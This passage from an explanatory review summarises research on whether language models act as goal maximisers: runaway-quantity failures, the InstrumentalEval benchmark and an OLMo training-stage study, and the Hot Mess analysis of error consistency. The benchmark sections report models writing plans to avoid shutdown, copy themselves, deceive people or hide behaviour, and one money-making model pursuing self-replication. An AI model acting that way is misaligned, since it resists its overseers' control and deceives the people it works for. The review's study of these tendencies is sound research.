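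Pihlakas and Kuriakose say that these failures aren't true specification gaming, because the actions with the highest rewards were also the ones the researchers wanted. Among other explanations, they suggest that a model may start copying the pattern of its own earlier actions instead of responding to the situation. That would make the failures plain errors, but the models may instead have learned a tendency to maximise one thing. Both models are now old, and the paper describes selected runs without saying how often each failure occurred. But the results show that a quantity can grow without limit even when the agent isn't choosing the best way to increase any score it has been given.

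### Instrumental goals during training

*Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer* (He et al., 2025) tested language models for instrumental convergence. Its hypothesis was that reinforcement learning would make models more likely to pursue intermediate goals such as self-preservation. The benchmark, InstrumentalEval, contains 76 tasks in which a model might produce plans to avoid shutdown, copy itself, deceive people or hide unwanted behaviour. In one early experiment, a model given the task of making money pursued self-replication. Instrumental convergence predicts this kind of step, but a written plan in an artificial scenario is weak evidence of a lasting goal.

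Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026) later tested the suspicion in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*. They gave the same 76 tasks to 16 successive versions of OLMo-3-7B-Think, which its developers had released from different stages of training. After learning from example answers, the model gave responses that counted as instrumental in 25.0 per cent of tasks. The rate rose to 38.2 per cent after training on preferences between answers. The next stage was reinforcement learning with rewards that a program could check, such as whether a maths answer was right. The rate reached 46.1 per cent early in this stage but ended at 11.8 per cent.

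In a less detailed comparison of a larger, 32-billion-parameter model, the rate also fell, from 35.5 per cent before reinforcement learning to 22.4 per cent at the end. Reinforcement learning therefore doesn't always make a model produce more of these responses, although a researcher who tested only an early version would have concluded the opposite.

The exact rates are uncertain because another AI model judged the responses. When Alparslan and colleagues checked its judgements against those of a second AI model, the two agreed on 88 per cent of responses from the final version but only 55 per cent from the version with the highest rate. They also limited every response to 1,024 tokens, or pieces of text, which could have cut off some reasoning before the model being tested reached a plan.

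The study doesn't show that a score was misspecified, because the rewards for maths and coding were unrelated to these tasks. Instrumental responses might come from a mislearned aim, imitation of stories about AI, or simple misunderstanding. No model gained any resources, and as Alparslan and colleagues acknowledge, the benchmark measures what a model writes and can't establish that it has a corresponding goal.

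### Consistent and inconsistent mistakes

A maximiser with the wrong objective should keep making mistakes that serve that objective. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere, tested how consistent models' errors are. The researchers divided error into squared bias, which measures how far a model's typical answer is from the right one, and variance, which measures how much its answers vary between attempts.

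For example, suppose the right answer is 10. A system that always answers 14 has an average squared error of 16, all of it due to bias. A system that answers 6 half the time and 14 the other half has the same average squared error, but all of it is due to variance. The study's measure, *error-incoherence*, is variance's share of the total error, so it is 0 for the first system and 1 for the second.

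Hägele and colleagues usually collected at least 30 attempts at each question. They tested models including Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini and o4-mini on science questions, coding tasks and questions about AI safety. The longer the models reasoned, or the more actions they took, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. This also held when the researchers compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question, so the difficulty of the questions alone can't explain it.

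Model size had a mixed effect. In the Qwen3 family, larger models' errors were more consistent than smaller models' on easy questions, but about as consistent or less so on the hardest ones. Hägele and colleagues conclude that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. They add that this makes research on reward hacking and misspecified goals relatively more important.

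The results are evidence against assuming that a hidden maximiser causes every failure, and most of the inconsistent failures look like plain errors. But a system with a consistent aim can still produce inconsistent results, just as a weak chess player who always tries to win may lose in a different way each time. A system that makes consistent errors may have a false belief, for example about chemistry, rather than a wrong goal.

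Error-incoherence is also a proportion, so it can rise while a system becomes more reliable. If squared bias falls from 20 to 2 and variance falls from 20 to 8, error-incoherence rises from 50 to 80 per cent. None of the tests gave a model the chance to pursue anything without limit, so they can't show what a highly capable system would do if it had that chance.
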